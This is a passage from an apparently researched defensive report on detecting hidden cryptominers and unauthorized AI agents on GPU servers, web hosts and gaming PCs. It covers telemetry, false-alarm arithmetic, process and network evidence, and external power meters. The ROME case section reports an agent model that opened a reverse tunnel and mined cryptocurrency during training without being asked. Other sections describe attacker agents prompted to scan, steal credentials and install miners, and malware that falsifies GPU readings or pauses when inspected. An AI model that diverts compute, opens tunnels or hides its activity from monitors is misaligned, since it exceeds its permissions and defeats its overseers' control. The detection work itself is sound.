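The miner trace is much closer to the open session than to the empty card. The miner's card drew 15 watts less than Vadari's, but Vadari found differences of about 23 watts between H100s in the same state, so a 15-watt difference between two L40S cards would not be unusual. Its clock is harder to explain, since it moved between 2,370 and 2,520 MHz while Vadari's stayed at the maximum. An open session with no work still fits the trace best. A log of completed calculations would have shown whether the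 miner was doing any work.

This undermines the paper's claim that its readings separate all six of its workloads. The paper distinguishes the miner from inference mainly by the traffic leaving the card over PCIe, which was 41 kilobytes a second for the miner and 627 for inference. If the miner was idle, the paper compared an idle program with a tiny network that occasionally returned results. The paper also trained no classifier and reported no error rate, so its results can't be compared with the other studies' scores.

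### Four sample readings

Without a tested classifier for telling mining from inference, a defender has to reason from how each loads the card. The readings below are invented, but they follow the measurements and calculations in the earlier sections.

| Card | GPU utilization | Video memory | Memory activity | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 80 GB | 100% for 10 to 20 seconds, then 0% for up to a minute | 72 GB throughout | High in bursts, otherwise zero | 350 to 420 W in bursts, otherwise about 120 W |
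| L40S, 48 GB | 0% | 0.6 GB | Zero | 95 W, steady |
| RTX 3090, 24 GB | 99 to 100% all day | 3.2 GB | About 25% | 345 to 350 W |
| A100, 80 GB | 100% for ten minutes | 4.5 GB | Near its maximum | About 60% of the card's limit |

The H100 is running inference. It pauses for up to a minute at a time, which a miner at full speed doesn't do. It also has 72 GB of memory reserved, which is vLLM's default on this card and more than any coin in the earlier table needs. The pauses suggest that one person or one agent is using the model, but they can't show which, or whether the owner allowed it. A gaming card would show the same pauses at lower power. The small models in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* peaked at 101 to 140 watts.

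The L40S is running neither mining nor inference. Some program has opened the card but isn't using it, and 0.6 GB of memory is too little for any but the smallest language models. The rule in the L40S paper would classify this card as mining. If the memory reading were 35 GB, the most likely explanation would be a loaded model waiting for its next prompt.

The RTX 3090 is probably mining, because its figures match Basu's readings from a Pearl miner and a model writing text would normally use far more of the memory bandwidth. But the load could also be an innocent job, such as a small model sorting long documents into categories. Such a model spends nearly all its time in prefill, which needs little bandwidth, and could run all day with a long enough queue. A long scientific calculation could look the same, so the owner should first find out whether anyone has scheduled either kind of job.

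On an A100, telemetry can fail to distinguish an Ethereum Classic miner from a small language model. The miner needs 4,280 MB for its table and a little more for the program. A 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs 3.5 GB for its weights, and a modest KV cache would bring it to the same total if it ran on llama.cpp rather than vLLM. Both would read memory almost as fast as the card allows. Utilization would stay at 100% for the miner, and also for the model if requests kept arriving. Power draw doesn't distinguish them either, because both are memory-bound.

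A longer recording might show whether the A100 is mining or running a model. A model's power draw should rise and fall with the number of requests, and its utilization should drop if they run out. A matrix-unit reading from DCGM would be quicker, since only the model needs those units. Detailed profilers supply many more readings, but they slow the workload too much to leave running. Rahman and Tajdari cite WAVE, which uses one to distinguish types of inference with 87 to 93% accuracy but adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time.

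### When illicit programs are rare

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if almost all the cards it checks are innocent. Suppose that a company has 10,000 cards and that 10 of them are running an illicit program. No study has measured the error rates for this task, so the example borrows Rahman and Tajdari's rates for detecting training: 98.9% detection and 3.06% false alarms. They serve only as an illustration. One check of every card would give

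illicit cards flagged: 10 × 0.989 ≈ 10

innocent cards flagged: 9,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 306

The detector finds essentially all the illicit cards, but only about 3% of its 316 alarms are genuine. Its accuracy would be 96.9%, while a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge a detector of rare events.

In general, if r is the share of cards that are illicit, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

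share of alarms that are genuine = d × r ÷ (d × r + f × (1 − r))

In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a thirtieth of the borrowed figure, for half the alarms to be genuine. Even the magnetic sensor's average rate of 0.31% would produce about 31 false alarms for every 10 real ones.

Continuous monitoring adds to the problem. Rahman and Tajdari's windows start every 15 seconds, or 5,760 checks per card per day. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, an average card that isn't mining would trigger about 176 false alarms a day. A defender would have to combine many checks into one verdict instead of reacting to each.

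If the errors were random, requiring two alarms in a row would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.0306², or about 0.09%, and flag 9 innocent cards instead of 306, while still catching nearly all the illicit ones. But many errors probably come from legitimate programs that resemble the target, as PassMark did in Tanana's test. A program like that would trigger the second alarm for the same reason as the first.

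Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives each window a probability, so a defender can also raise the threshold for an alarm, which reduces false alarms but misses more cases. A higher threshold makes more sense when an alarm shuts down a customer's server than when it only prompts someone to glance at a list of running programs, because a mistaken shutdown does more harm.

The same error rates produce far fewer false alarms on a short list of suspect cards. If other evidence had narrowed the search to 100 cards that included all 10 illicit ones, the detector would flag those 10 and about 3 others.

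## What do processes and files give away, and can a compromised machine be believed?

The evidence that could narrow a search from 10,000 cards to 100 comes mostly from the operating system, which tracks files, running programs and network connections. Miners and language models leave different traces there as soon as they arrive. But an intruder who controls the operating system can falsify what it reports, so a defender also needs measurements from outside it.

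### Arrival and start-up

A miner is a small program. Akamai, a company that delivers and filters internet traffic, ran a decoy language-model server and analysed an attack on it. The intruder's software installed XMRig, a common Monero miner, in a file of 2.6 MB, along with a 21 MB program to handle its network traffic. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier sections takes 35 GB at 4 bits, more than 13,000 times as much as the miner. The difference shows in how long each would take to download:

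| Files | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| XMRig | 2.6 MB | 0.2 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| XMRig and its networking program | 23.6 MB | 2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 2 GB | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 35 GB | 47 minutes | 4 minutes 40 seconds |

The miner would barely show up in a firewall log. A 35 GB download would stand out on many networks, but it would look routine on a server whose owner often downloads models or datasets.

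The model also needs a program to run it. vLLM needs several gigabytes of supporting libraries, while llama.cpp is much smaller. The weight files that llama.cpp uses begin with the letters GGUF, so a defender can search for them by content even if someone has renamed them.

Both workloads need a working driver to use a graphics card. Virus Bulletin's *Cryptojacking on the Fly* (2022) describes how the criminal group TeamTNT installed NVIDIA drivers inside containers it had broken into, to mine on the GPU. An unexplained driver installation suggests that somebody wants to use the card, but doesn't show whether they want it for mining or inference.

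Disk reads at start-up can distinguish a 4-billion-parameter model from a RandomX miner, though both end up using about 2 GB of system memory. The machine loads the model from a file, so it normally reads about 2 GB from disk. The miner calculates its dataset, so its memory use grows with almost no reading. This test can fail if the model file has only just been saved to the machine, because the operating system may still hold a copy in memory.

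A miner may also request memory in "huge pages". Linux normally allocates memory in 4-kilobyte pages, but programs can request 2 MiB pages, which speed up random access to large tables. The Monero miner in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* used huge pages to raise its hash rate. RandomX's 2,080 MiB dataset fills 1,040 of them, and each thread's scratch space takes one more. A machine that suddenly has about 1,050 huge pages in use may therefore be mining. Some databases use huge pages too, so the owner should check which program requested them.

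A search of the disk alone can miss a miner. Group-IB, a security company, investigated that same miner in May 2026 and found that it kept running after its file was no longer on the disk. The list of running programs and the contents of memory can still reveal such a miner. A model can also keep running without its files, but it would need another 35 GB download after a restart.

### Daily running

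Most miners need to stay connected to a pool for as long as they run. A Monero pool has to send at least 720 new jobs a day, one for each new block. These messages are short, and their total size is tiny compared with a model download. Akamai's *Cryptominers’ Anatomy* identified miners across many industries from their traffic to public pools. Some operators disguise or reroute this traffic, so a list of known pool addresses won't catch every miner.

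Once its weights are on the machine, a language model can generate text without a network connection. Network monitoring can therefore detect a miner on any day it runs, but may be able to detect a model only while its weights are downloading.

A model server usually waits for requests on a numbered network port. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, uses port 11434 by default, and the attack on Akamai's decoy came in through that port. A defender can check which program owns each open port. An open port is a reason to inspect a program, but it doesn't prove that the program serves a model, since the miner in Akamai's case also opened one for local traffic with its networking program. An agent that loads the model into its own process doesn't need a port.

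A mining program only mines, but the software that arrives with it often does more. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) reports on malware that Black Lotus Labs, a security research group, named PoeLLM. PoeLLM runs two mining programs, accepts remote commands and makes each infected server scan the internet for new victims. Recently, groups of these servers also began targeting login services. A server that contacts many unfamiliar hosts could therefore belong to a mining botnet, so this behaviour alone doesn't show that it is running an AI agent.

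### What an agent does besides inference

An agent has to act on the machine to be useful to its operator. It starts shells, runs tools, reads and writes files, and contacts whatever hosts its task requires. Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions averaged about 28 seconds a step. At that pace, an agent that never waited for people would take about 3,000 steps a day. If a third of them started a new program, the operating system would record about 1,000 new processes. By contrast, the malware in Akamai's case scheduled one routine check of whether the miner was still running, and repeated it unchanged every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day.

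These records can expose an agent more readily than its processor load does. Many kinds of legitimate work also use a processor fully, and a defender may need hours of readings to rule them out. But a single command that searches for passwords or copies a database to an unknown server warrants immediate investigation. Process records also show which program started which, so a defender can notice, for example, that a web server has opened a shell, which few web servers need to do.

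Elastic Security Labs, the research arm of a company that sells monitoring software, describes an audit of 13 million actions by AI coding agents, with every shell command and file read logged as a separate event. The audit uses hooks in Cursor, a coding program, so it covers agents that the owner has installed. An intruder's agent wouldn't send its records to the owner, so the defender would have to rely on the operating system's process log. Elastic also claims that its existing detection rules match every stage of the Hugging Face breach, in which AI agents attacked a company that hosts models. The vendor made this assessment after the breach, and it doesn't show how many false alarms the rules would raise on ordinary days.

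Agents tend to leave written records. A model has no memory between sessions except what its software feeds back to it, so an agent that works for days needs to store its notes and past conversations somewhere. A miner needs to store little beyond its settings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exposed Server Reveals Rhysida Affiliate’s AI Use in Cyber-Attacks* describes a server on which a ransomware group's affiliate had used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The affiliate relied on the tool's session data, saved outputs and project files to carry context from one session to the next. That server belonged to the criminals, though, and an agent on a victim's machine could keep its notes elsewhere.

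On a developer's machine, this activity may look normal. Elastic Security Labs wrote in April 2026 that coding assistants were becoming standard in engineering work, and that security teams struggled to see what the assistants were doing. These assistants run the same shells, install the same packages and write the same kinds of session files as an intruder's agent would.

Even a reverse tunnel, a connection that a machine opens to the outside and that outsiders can then use to reach back in, can be part of ordinary work. Elastic's researchers examined tunnels that coding agents had started and advised treating them as high-severity events even when they look like routine development. That advice makes sense because a tunnel can expose the machine whoever started it, but it also means that developers will trigger some of the alarms.

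### Fingerprints from driver calls

The graphics driver, the part of the operating system that manages the card, sits between process records and hardware counters. A program must call the driver to open a session, reserve video memory or map that memory for its own use. In *Fingeprinting GPU workloads with eBPF*, Gogela (2025) uses the sequence of these calls to identify what a program is doing. eBPF is a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the operating system whenever a chosen event occurs. Gogela, who works at the security company Trend Micro, attached such programs to NVIDIA's driver and recorded which functions each workload called, how often and when.

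The study is unusually relevant here because it covers AI training, inference and cryptocurrency mining as separate workloads. The abstract describes the fingerprints as distinct and reproducible and reports "high accuracy", but gives no figure. It also doesn't state how many programs, cards or coins were tested, so the result can't be compared with the accuracy rates in the previous section.

The method is plausible because a miner sets up at most one table and then repeats the same kernel, whereas a model server reserves space for weights and a KV cache and moves far more data to the card. But programs on NVIDIA cards generally submit kernels directly to the card, without calling the operating system each time. The fingerprint therefore probably reflects how a program sets itself up and manages memory more than the calculation it performs. If so, a monitor that starts after the program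 has loaded would have less evidence to use. A software update might also change the fingerprint, even if the calculation stays the same.

### The ROME case

An AI agent has already diverted graphics cards to mining without permission. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the incident, which happened while a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training ROME, an agent model. The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent's successful attempts at tasks in a test environment.

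Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that resembled cryptomining. The team first assumed that someone had misconfigured the network or broken in from outside. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time.

The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with records of the training runs. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes when the agent was calling tools and running code, and according to the model's logs, the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic. In one episode the agent opened a reverse tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. It also used some of the GPU capacity meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. None of the task prompts included a request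 for tunnelling or mining.

The paper states that the first signal came from security monitoring, not from the training curves. It doesn't mention an alarm from GPU telemetry, which isn't surprising, because the cluster's normal load is so uneven that a monitor would have trouble noticing some extra work. According to the paper, demand for the GPUs peaks whenever the agent starts a new batch of attempts, then falls until only a few slow ones remain. Training comes in short bursts.

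The paper doesn't publish the logs or state which coin was mined, on how many cards, or for how long. The team calls the behaviour a side effect of training an agent to use tools freely. The matching times and the model's logs are good evidence that the agent started the commands, but weaker evidence about why. The account doesn't establish whether the agent wrote the mining code or ran code it had found or downloaded.

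Records of the agent's tool calls might have revealed the tunnel sooner. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) revisits the case and considers a rule that lists the hosts an agent may contact. If the agent had opened the tunnel through a tool that recorded its destination, the rule could have flagged it. But the rule would miss a tunnel opened inside a shell command, because the record would contain no separate entry for the destination. It would also generally miss the GPU use. A firewall is better suited to detecting the tunnel because the traffic has to pass through it, whichever program sent it.

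### When the machine's own readings are false

In the ROME case, nobody reported that the training servers had given false information. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) relays Elastic's report on a mining intrusion from late October 2026, which Elastic tracks as REF3364. The intruders ran miners on the CPUs and GPUs of Linux machines, and these machines did give false information. They under-reported GPU load, temperature and power, and left some processes and files out of their listings.

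A compromised machine can report false values, which undermines most of the methods described so far. nvidia-smi and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, with its nine readings, both get their data through NVML. If that library reports false values, their results will agree but be wrong, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't help. Driver-call fingerprints come from a different part of the system, but someone with full control of the operating system could interfere with those too.

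The intruders left some evidence before the mining started. They entered through an exposed service for running jobs on a cluster, and one of their first jobs listed the machine's graphics cards and sent the list to an outside server. A firewall log kept on another device could still include a record of that transfer after the machine's own records had become unreliable.

Inspecting the machine more often isn't a reliable remedy, because the miner can react to being inspected. Elastic Security Labs' *Fake Installers to Monero* describes a miner that stops whenever analysis tools are running, so an owner who opens one would see an idle machine. An external power meter would still record the load falling when the inspection began and rising again afterwards.

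Monitoring can also fail because readings stop arriving. DCGM Exporter is an NVIDIA program that publishes a server's GPU readings over the network. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers exposing these readings to anyone on the internet, and that outsiders could crash the exporter on hundreds of them. NVIDIA published a security bulletin in July 2026. Missing readings should trigger their own alarm, since a dashboard that shows a gap as zero would make a busy card look idle.

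### Measurements from outside the operating system

A program can change the numbers the operating system reports, but the card still draws current, gives off heat and exchanges data with the network. Four kinds of equipment can measure some of this independently of the operating system.

Many servers have a management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own software and often its own network connection. It reads the power supplies, fans and temperature sensors, and keeps working even when the main operating system is off. On many data-centre servers, it can also read the graphics cards' temperature and power over a separate link. If the operating system reports an idle card while the controller records high power and fast fans, the owner has good reason to distrust the operating system. The controller isn't perfectly independent, because it shares a board with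 the server and an intruder on the server may be able to reach it. Its readings are most useful if another machine collects and stores them.

A power meter at the rack or wall socket is further removed from the compromised machine and allows a rough check on the power the card reports. On Rahman and Tajdari's desktop, the meter should show 76 watts plus 0.97 times the card's reported power. If the card reports 100 watts but is really drawing 300, the meter will show about 367 watts instead of the expected 173. That gap of 194 watts is about five times the typical error of 38 watts, so a defender could be fairly confident that something is wrong. The constants apply to that one desktop, and an owner would need to measure them afresh for each type of machine. Work on the ordinary processor also raises wall power, so the check needs to allow for it.

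The same gap is easy to miss on a meter that covers many machines. In a rack drawing 10 kilowatts, 194 watts is less than 2% of the total, so a meter on each outlet is much more useful than one for the whole rack.

An agent's pauses lower its average hidden load. Suppose an agent's model on an H100 is active 29% of the time at 385 watts and otherwise leaves the card at 122 watts. The card would average about 198 watts, 126 more than an empty card. A miner that drew 385 watts continuously would add 313 watts. An hourly average could reveal either if the rest of the load were steady, but the agent's excess would be less than half the miner's. Readings every few seconds would also show the agent's bursts.

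The provider can also measure from the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a shared server. The hypervisor allocates processor time and memory and usually handles disk and network traffic, so it has its own record of all four. This makes it easy to catch a virtual machine that reports an idle processor while using eight cores continuously. Graphics cards are harder to check because, if the hypervisor has assigned a whole card to one virtual machine, the card's counters are normally available only inside that machine. The provider then has to rely on the management controller or a power meter.

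Customers who rent virtual machines usually can't read any of these instruments, so they depend on the provider. *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes how automated monitoring at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, identified a mining campaign that began on 2 November 2025 and used stolen account credentials. The monitoring service combined signals from several data sources, so its alert didn't depend on one machine's report about itself.

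A switch or firewall can also record the destination, time and size of each connection, even when encryption conceals the contents. Its records would show a miner's lasting connection, a model's large download or an agent's visits to varied hosts. Forwarding logs in real time to a system that intruders can't alter helps protect process records too. Group-IB recommends this in the coverage of the miner that ran without its file, because the operators had stopped the local logging services and tampered with login records. Such a system preserves what the machine recorded before the tampering, but it can't correct false entries that arrive later.

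Power readings and network volumes can show that a machine is hiding work, but they often can't identify the program. To identify it, an investigator can copy the machine's memory, preferably through the hypervisor, and then examine its disk from a computer known to be clean. Restarting the machine before copying its memory would erase whatever existed only there, and in the REF3364 case the concealment software could load again from the machine's own disk.

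## On which machines would a miner or an agent stand out?

A reading of 350 watts is suspicious only on a card that normally draws something else, however trustworthy the meter. One way to express this is to divide the excess by the card's usual variation:

distance from normal = (reading − usual average) ÷ usual standard deviation

Suppose that an idle H100 draws an average of 72 watts, with a standard deviation of 2 watts. A reading of 350 watts would be 139 standard deviations above that average. The same reading would hardly stand out on a busy research computer. In *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads*, Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) studied 118,276 jobs on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The jobs' peak power averaged 244 watts with a standard deviation of 134, so a peak of 350 watts would be only 0.8 standard deviations above average.

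### What is normal on a research computer

A small memory footprint wouldn't make a miner unusual on Perlmutter either. In July 2024, the month that Sencan and colleagues studied, 37% of jobs never used more than 15% of a card's 40 GB of memory. That is 6 GB, enough to mine Pearl or Ethereum Classic. High utilization was common too, with 63% of jobs reaching at least 75% at some point.

The paper reports low-memory jobs and high-utilization jobs separately, but the two groups overlap. Low-memory jobs took 37% of node-hours (machines multiplied by running time) and high-utilization jobs took 80%. These shares add up to 117%, so at least 17% of node-hours went to jobs in both groups, where a miner would also fall.

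Some ordinary jobs use as much GPU memory as a large language model would. Cankur, Austin and colleagues examined 75,703 Perlmutter jobs from March 2025 in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*. Of the 2,947 jobs that specifically requested 80 GB cards, 55% peaked at no more than half the memory, but 17% used 90 to 100% of it. A vLLM server that reserved its usual 72 GB would look like one of that 17%.

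Nor does the steadiness of the load help much. Cankur and colleagues measure it as

imbalance = 1 − average utilization ÷ peak utilization

A miner that held a card at 100% utilization would score 0 and resemble an ordinary busy job. Among jobs that averaged at least 70% utilization, 89% scored below 0.30. An agent whose model was active 29% of the time would score 0.71 and resemble an ordinary idle job. Among jobs that averaged under 30% utilization, two-thirds scored above 0.70.

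The type of arithmetic is more revealing. On Perlmutter, 44% of jobs used only the double-precision units, which scientific simulations need, and another 18% used those together with the matrix units. Mining and inference on a graphics card generally need no double precision. An Ethash miner would appear to use only the single-precision units, because that counter includes integer work, and only 6% of jobs showed this pattern. A language model or a Pearl miner would probably use the matrix units, alone or with single precision, as about 10% of jobs did. These groups are approximate because the classification ignores very low activity, but they leave a defender far fewer jobs to check.

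Perlmutter also has rules that an illicit program would struggle to follow. Its queues end every job after 48 hours at most, so a legitimate user couldn't produce a load that continued for a week. Every load should also match a scheduled job under a named account. Cankur and colleagues discarded readings that matched no job because they couldn't analyse them, but a defender should look at such readings first.

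Intruders may already have exploited research computing. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, reports that suspected members of UNC6508, an espionage group linked to China, installed an openly downloadable model in breached cloud environments. The group has targeted academic, medical and military research organizations. The Financial Times has also reported that intruders installed their own models on company servers.

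Ticong suggests that unauthorized AI work may be easier to overlook at research sites because they already use so much computing. Perlmutter's utilization and memory figures support this, but a site that matches every load to a project and a user still has a good chance of finding the unauthorized work. Some of the group's earlier intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year, but they involved stolen credentials and email, so they are weak evidence about how long a heavy computing load would stay hidden.

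The Perlmutter studies don't cover commercial AI servers, web servers or home computers. For those, the expected changes follow from how people use the machines and from the loads described earlier:

| Host | Normal load | With a miner | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server that runs AI models | Video memory nearly full; bursts and pauses | On the card, the pauses disappear; on the processor, a steady load and about 2 GB of memory | If it uses the owner's model, more requests and no new model process |
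| Idle rented server with an H100 | 0% utilization, empty memory, about 72 W | Near 100% utilization, a few gigabytes occupied, several hundred watts | 35 GB or more occupied, bursts of work, about 122 W between them |
| Small web server without a graphics card | Rises and falls with the number of visitors | Processor busy day and night; about 2 GB of memory | With a model hosted elsewhere, about 185 MB and short bursts from tools |
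| Gaming PC | Heavy during games, light otherwise | Heavy load while nobody is playing | Several gigabytes of video memory occupied between games, with bursts of work |

### A server that already runs AI models

An intruder who sends prompts to the owner's model uses a program that is already running. The weights and the space for the KV cache are already in memory, and the extra request joins the queue and runs through the same kernels as the others. The process list and the memory reading stay the same, and utilization rises only if the card would otherwise have been idle.

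An agent can stand out much more in a server's request log than in its GPU load. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes one address that sent a 140,000-character prompt to an open Ollama server on 20 March 2026. The prompt contained the full instructions for Strix, an AI agent that tests systems for weaknesses by attacking them, and told it to work for at least 2,000 steps. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 35,000 tokens, which an H100 running a 70-billion-parameter model would need at least five seconds to process. Five seconds of full load is unremarkable on such a card, but a prompt that long is conspicuous on a server where people ask short questions.

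Symantec, a security company, caught another such agent with a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, the operators sent the decoy their full working prompt, including about 74 tool definitions. The agent was meant to scan for new targets, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

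This plan would divide the load between victims, with the model's owner paying for the inference and the mining running on the machines the agent broke into. A day later, the honeypot received a request from a different address to decode a command that turned out to install XMRig. The honeypot recorded the requests without carrying them out, so its records are evidence of what the operators wanted, but not that the agent could do it.

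An agent that takes 28 seconds per step, as in the coding sessions described earlier, would need about 32 days for 100,000 steps and would make roughly 3,000 requests a day. On a company server that normally handles 2,000 requests a day, the agent would more than double the traffic and keep running through the night. On a server that handles 200,000, it would add 1.5%, which is less than the day-to-day variation on many servers.

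Counting requests alone can also mislead. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, and most were only probing for models, keys or exposed files. A defender would learn more from counting the tokens each address or account uses, because an agent uses many more than a probe does.

Sysdig, a cloud security company, cites a count of roughly 175,000 Ollama servers exposed to the internet in more than 130 countries. On 12 June 2026, Sysdig observed an attacker using a victim's exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool.

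Mining on the same server would require a separate program, and if that program used the graphics card, it would fill the pauses between requests. In the replays by Lei and colleagues, cards serving a model were idle for 14 to 76% of the time. A miner would reduce that to almost nothing and slow the model's answers by competing for the card. The miner might also run short of memory. A vLLM server that reserves 72 GB of an 80 GB card leaves 8 GB, which is enough for Ethereum Classic's table but not for Conflux's, which needs 8.56 GB.

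In several reported cases, though, the miner was XMRig, which normally runs on the CPU. The PoeLLM malware installs it along with a second miner called Iron. Help Net Security reports that PoeLLM has infected more than 3,400 servers since April 2026, and that most appear to run vulnerable versions of AI software such as LiteLLM and Ollama. The graphics card's readings would look normal on such a server, so the owner would have to check the CPU too.

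Many of these "AI servers" may not have a graphics card. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* explains that LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to models elsewhere, whereas Ollama runs models on the owner's hardware. Lumen, the company behind the PoeLLM research, mentions access to GPUs as one reason criminals target AI infrastructure, but that reason doesn't fit the gateways well. A gateway mostly forwards text, so its processor should have little to do. Even a miner held to half the processor's capacity, like the one in Akamai's *Decentralized Threat*, should be obvious to anyone who checks its load.

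Owners don't always check their machines. TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers* reports that Cybernews researchers found 98 servers running the chat interface OpenWebUI without login protection. Intruders had already compromised 45 of them, which were running miners and programs that steal credentials. Only 11 were working normally. The article's summary lists another 33 as showing signs of compromise, but its main text attributes their problems to configuration conflicts and system errors. So 45 is the safer count of compromised servers, nearly half of the 98.

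An intruder on a gateway can use its processor or the paid models it connects to. Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes apparent mining on 12 June 2026 from a rented Amazon server named LiteLLM-Proxy, which also had access to models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for commercial AI models. Mining would have shown up in the server's processor readings, while theft of the model access would barely have affected them.

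Some intruders mainly want that access. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) describes malware that searches for Ollama, OpenWebUI and similar services, then collects cloud keys and lists of available models. The last 100 records on its operator's dashboard included 47 sets of credentials and 41 lists of models, some labelled as cloud models. The dashboard also shows a count of 3,811 unique Amazon keys, but its totals are inconsistent, so that number is doubtful. Anyone who used those keys from another computer would put no load on the server that leaked them.

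### A rented GPU server standing idle

A miner or an agent is easiest to notice on a server that should be idle. The defender doesn't have to tell mining from inference, because neither should be running. A rule that flags any program holding more than a gigabyte of video memory would catch all the miners and models in the earlier examples that use the graphics card. A single reading would usually be enough, even during an agent's pauses, because the model's weights stay in memory while it waits.

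The false alarms would differ from a classifier's. Someone in the company may have started a test without telling anyone, which a phone call can settle, or a monitoring tool may have opened the card, which the memory reading can show. Ticong recommends tracing unusual computing to an approved project and user, which is much quicker for one server than for a thousand busy ones.

An idle H100 is also the most useful of these machines to an intruder who wants to run a model. It can hold 70 billion parameters at 4 bits with 45 GB left for the KV cache, and the download is likely to be quick on a data-centre connection. But an agent would be easier to notice there, because the server has no other users' work for it to blend in with.

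A miner or an agent may go unnoticed on a forgotten server. A company that rents a machine by the hour usually pays the same whether the card is busy or idle, so an intruder's use won't change the invoice. If nobody reads the telemetry either, the load could continue until the company ends the rental.

An intruder who controls the cloud account may rent new machines instead of looking for idle ones. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) covers a Google report that describes an attacker with a leaked GitHub token setting up powerful GPU servers at the victim's expense. A new server has no history to compare its load with, but it appears in the account's list of machines and on the next invoice. A company that never rents GPUs can treat the first one as an alarm.

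### A web server without a graphics card

Small web servers are of little use to a miner or an agent. Darktrace's *How attackers abuse the Chinese Nezha monitoring tool* draws on an attacker's dashboard, which listed 141 infected servers. Most had one or two processor cores and less than 4 GB of memory. This is a sample of poorly secured machines, not of web servers in general, but it gives an idea of what intruders find.

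A Monero miner can barely run on such a machine. Its 2,080 MiB dataset would take more than half of 4 GB, leaving the rest for the website and its database. On a 2 GB machine the miner would have to use RandomX's light mode, which was about a fifth as fast on the processor used in RandomX's own tests. Either way the owner would probably notice slow pages, because one or two cores can't mine at full speed and answer visitors promptly.

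Many of the servers on the dashboard were at 100% processor use. Darktrace suggests that other intruders may have been mining on them. That's plausible, but a small server can also reach 100% because its website is too busy. Visitor numbers would help to separate the two. Suppose a site normally uses 40% of its processor in the afternoon and 5% at four in the morning. A miner limited to half the processor would raise those readings to about 90% and 55%. A popular article could explain the afternoon reading, but 55% at four in the morning needs another explanation.

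A capable model is a much worse fit. The weights of a 4-billion-parameter model could squeeze into the same space as the miner's dataset, but the KV cache for a prompt as long as Strix's 35,000 tokens probably wouldn't fit in the remaining memory. Reading that prompt would also take the model about 280 trillion operations. That is nearly five minutes on a processor capable of a trillion operations a second, and about 47 minutes on a small rented server with a tenth of that speed.

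A large web server with 64 GB of memory could hold the 31.75-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the earlier section, which takes about 16 GB at 4 bits and might generate up to 30 tokens a second. The owner would then see an extra 16 GB of memory in use and the processor working hard in bursts that didn't match the site's traffic, which rarely has a legitimate cause on a web server.

On a small server, an intruder's agent would more likely call a model hosted elsewhere. The agent of this kind that Zheng and colleagues tested would use about 13% of a single-core server of similar speed. A miner would use much more, so processor use would be a poor way to find the agent. The processes it starts are a more promising sign. A web server runs the same few programs for months, so an agent that started 1,000 new processes a day would stand out.

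### A personal computer with a gaming card

Criminals already target gaming PCs. Microsoft (2026) describes a mining campaign that spread through fake download pages for tools such as HWMonitor, which displays a computer's temperatures and power, and FurMark, which tests a graphics card under heavy load. People who download these tools are likely to own a powerful card. Since March 2026, Microsoft has identified more than 150 malicious web domains connected with the campaign, but we can't infer from this how many PCs were mining.

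The campaign's targets are also more likely than most people to check their hardware readings. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft warns GPU mining malware is being spread to users* lists signs that might alert them: sudden drops in a game's frame rate, overheating and fans that stay loud. But the campaign's miner stopped when the owner was using the computer, which would have removed many of those signs.

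The best time to check is when nobody is using the computer. An idle gaming card might draw 20 watts, while an RTX 3090 that is mining could draw about 350. Over eight hours, a plug-in meter would clearly show the difference, an extra 2.6 kilowatt-hours. The household's electricity bill would make it much easier to miss, since at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour the mining would add about 40 cents a night, or $12 a month.

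A good gaming card can also hold a reasonably capable model. The same 31.75-billion-parameter model would fit on a 24 GB card and leave about 8 GB free. While the model was loaded, a game that needed more than the remaining memory would run badly or fail to start. Most owners would investigate if a game stopped working, though they might blame the game or the driver first.

Normal use varies more between home computers than between web servers. Someone who plays games and browses the web has no reason to have 16 GB of video memory occupied at three in the morning, but someone who runs local models as a hobby may see that every night. On the hobbyist's computer, an intruder's agent would be hard to notice from the graphics card's readings, but a miner would still stand out because it would keep the card busy during the long pauses between the owner's prompts.

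### Slow losses and sudden bills

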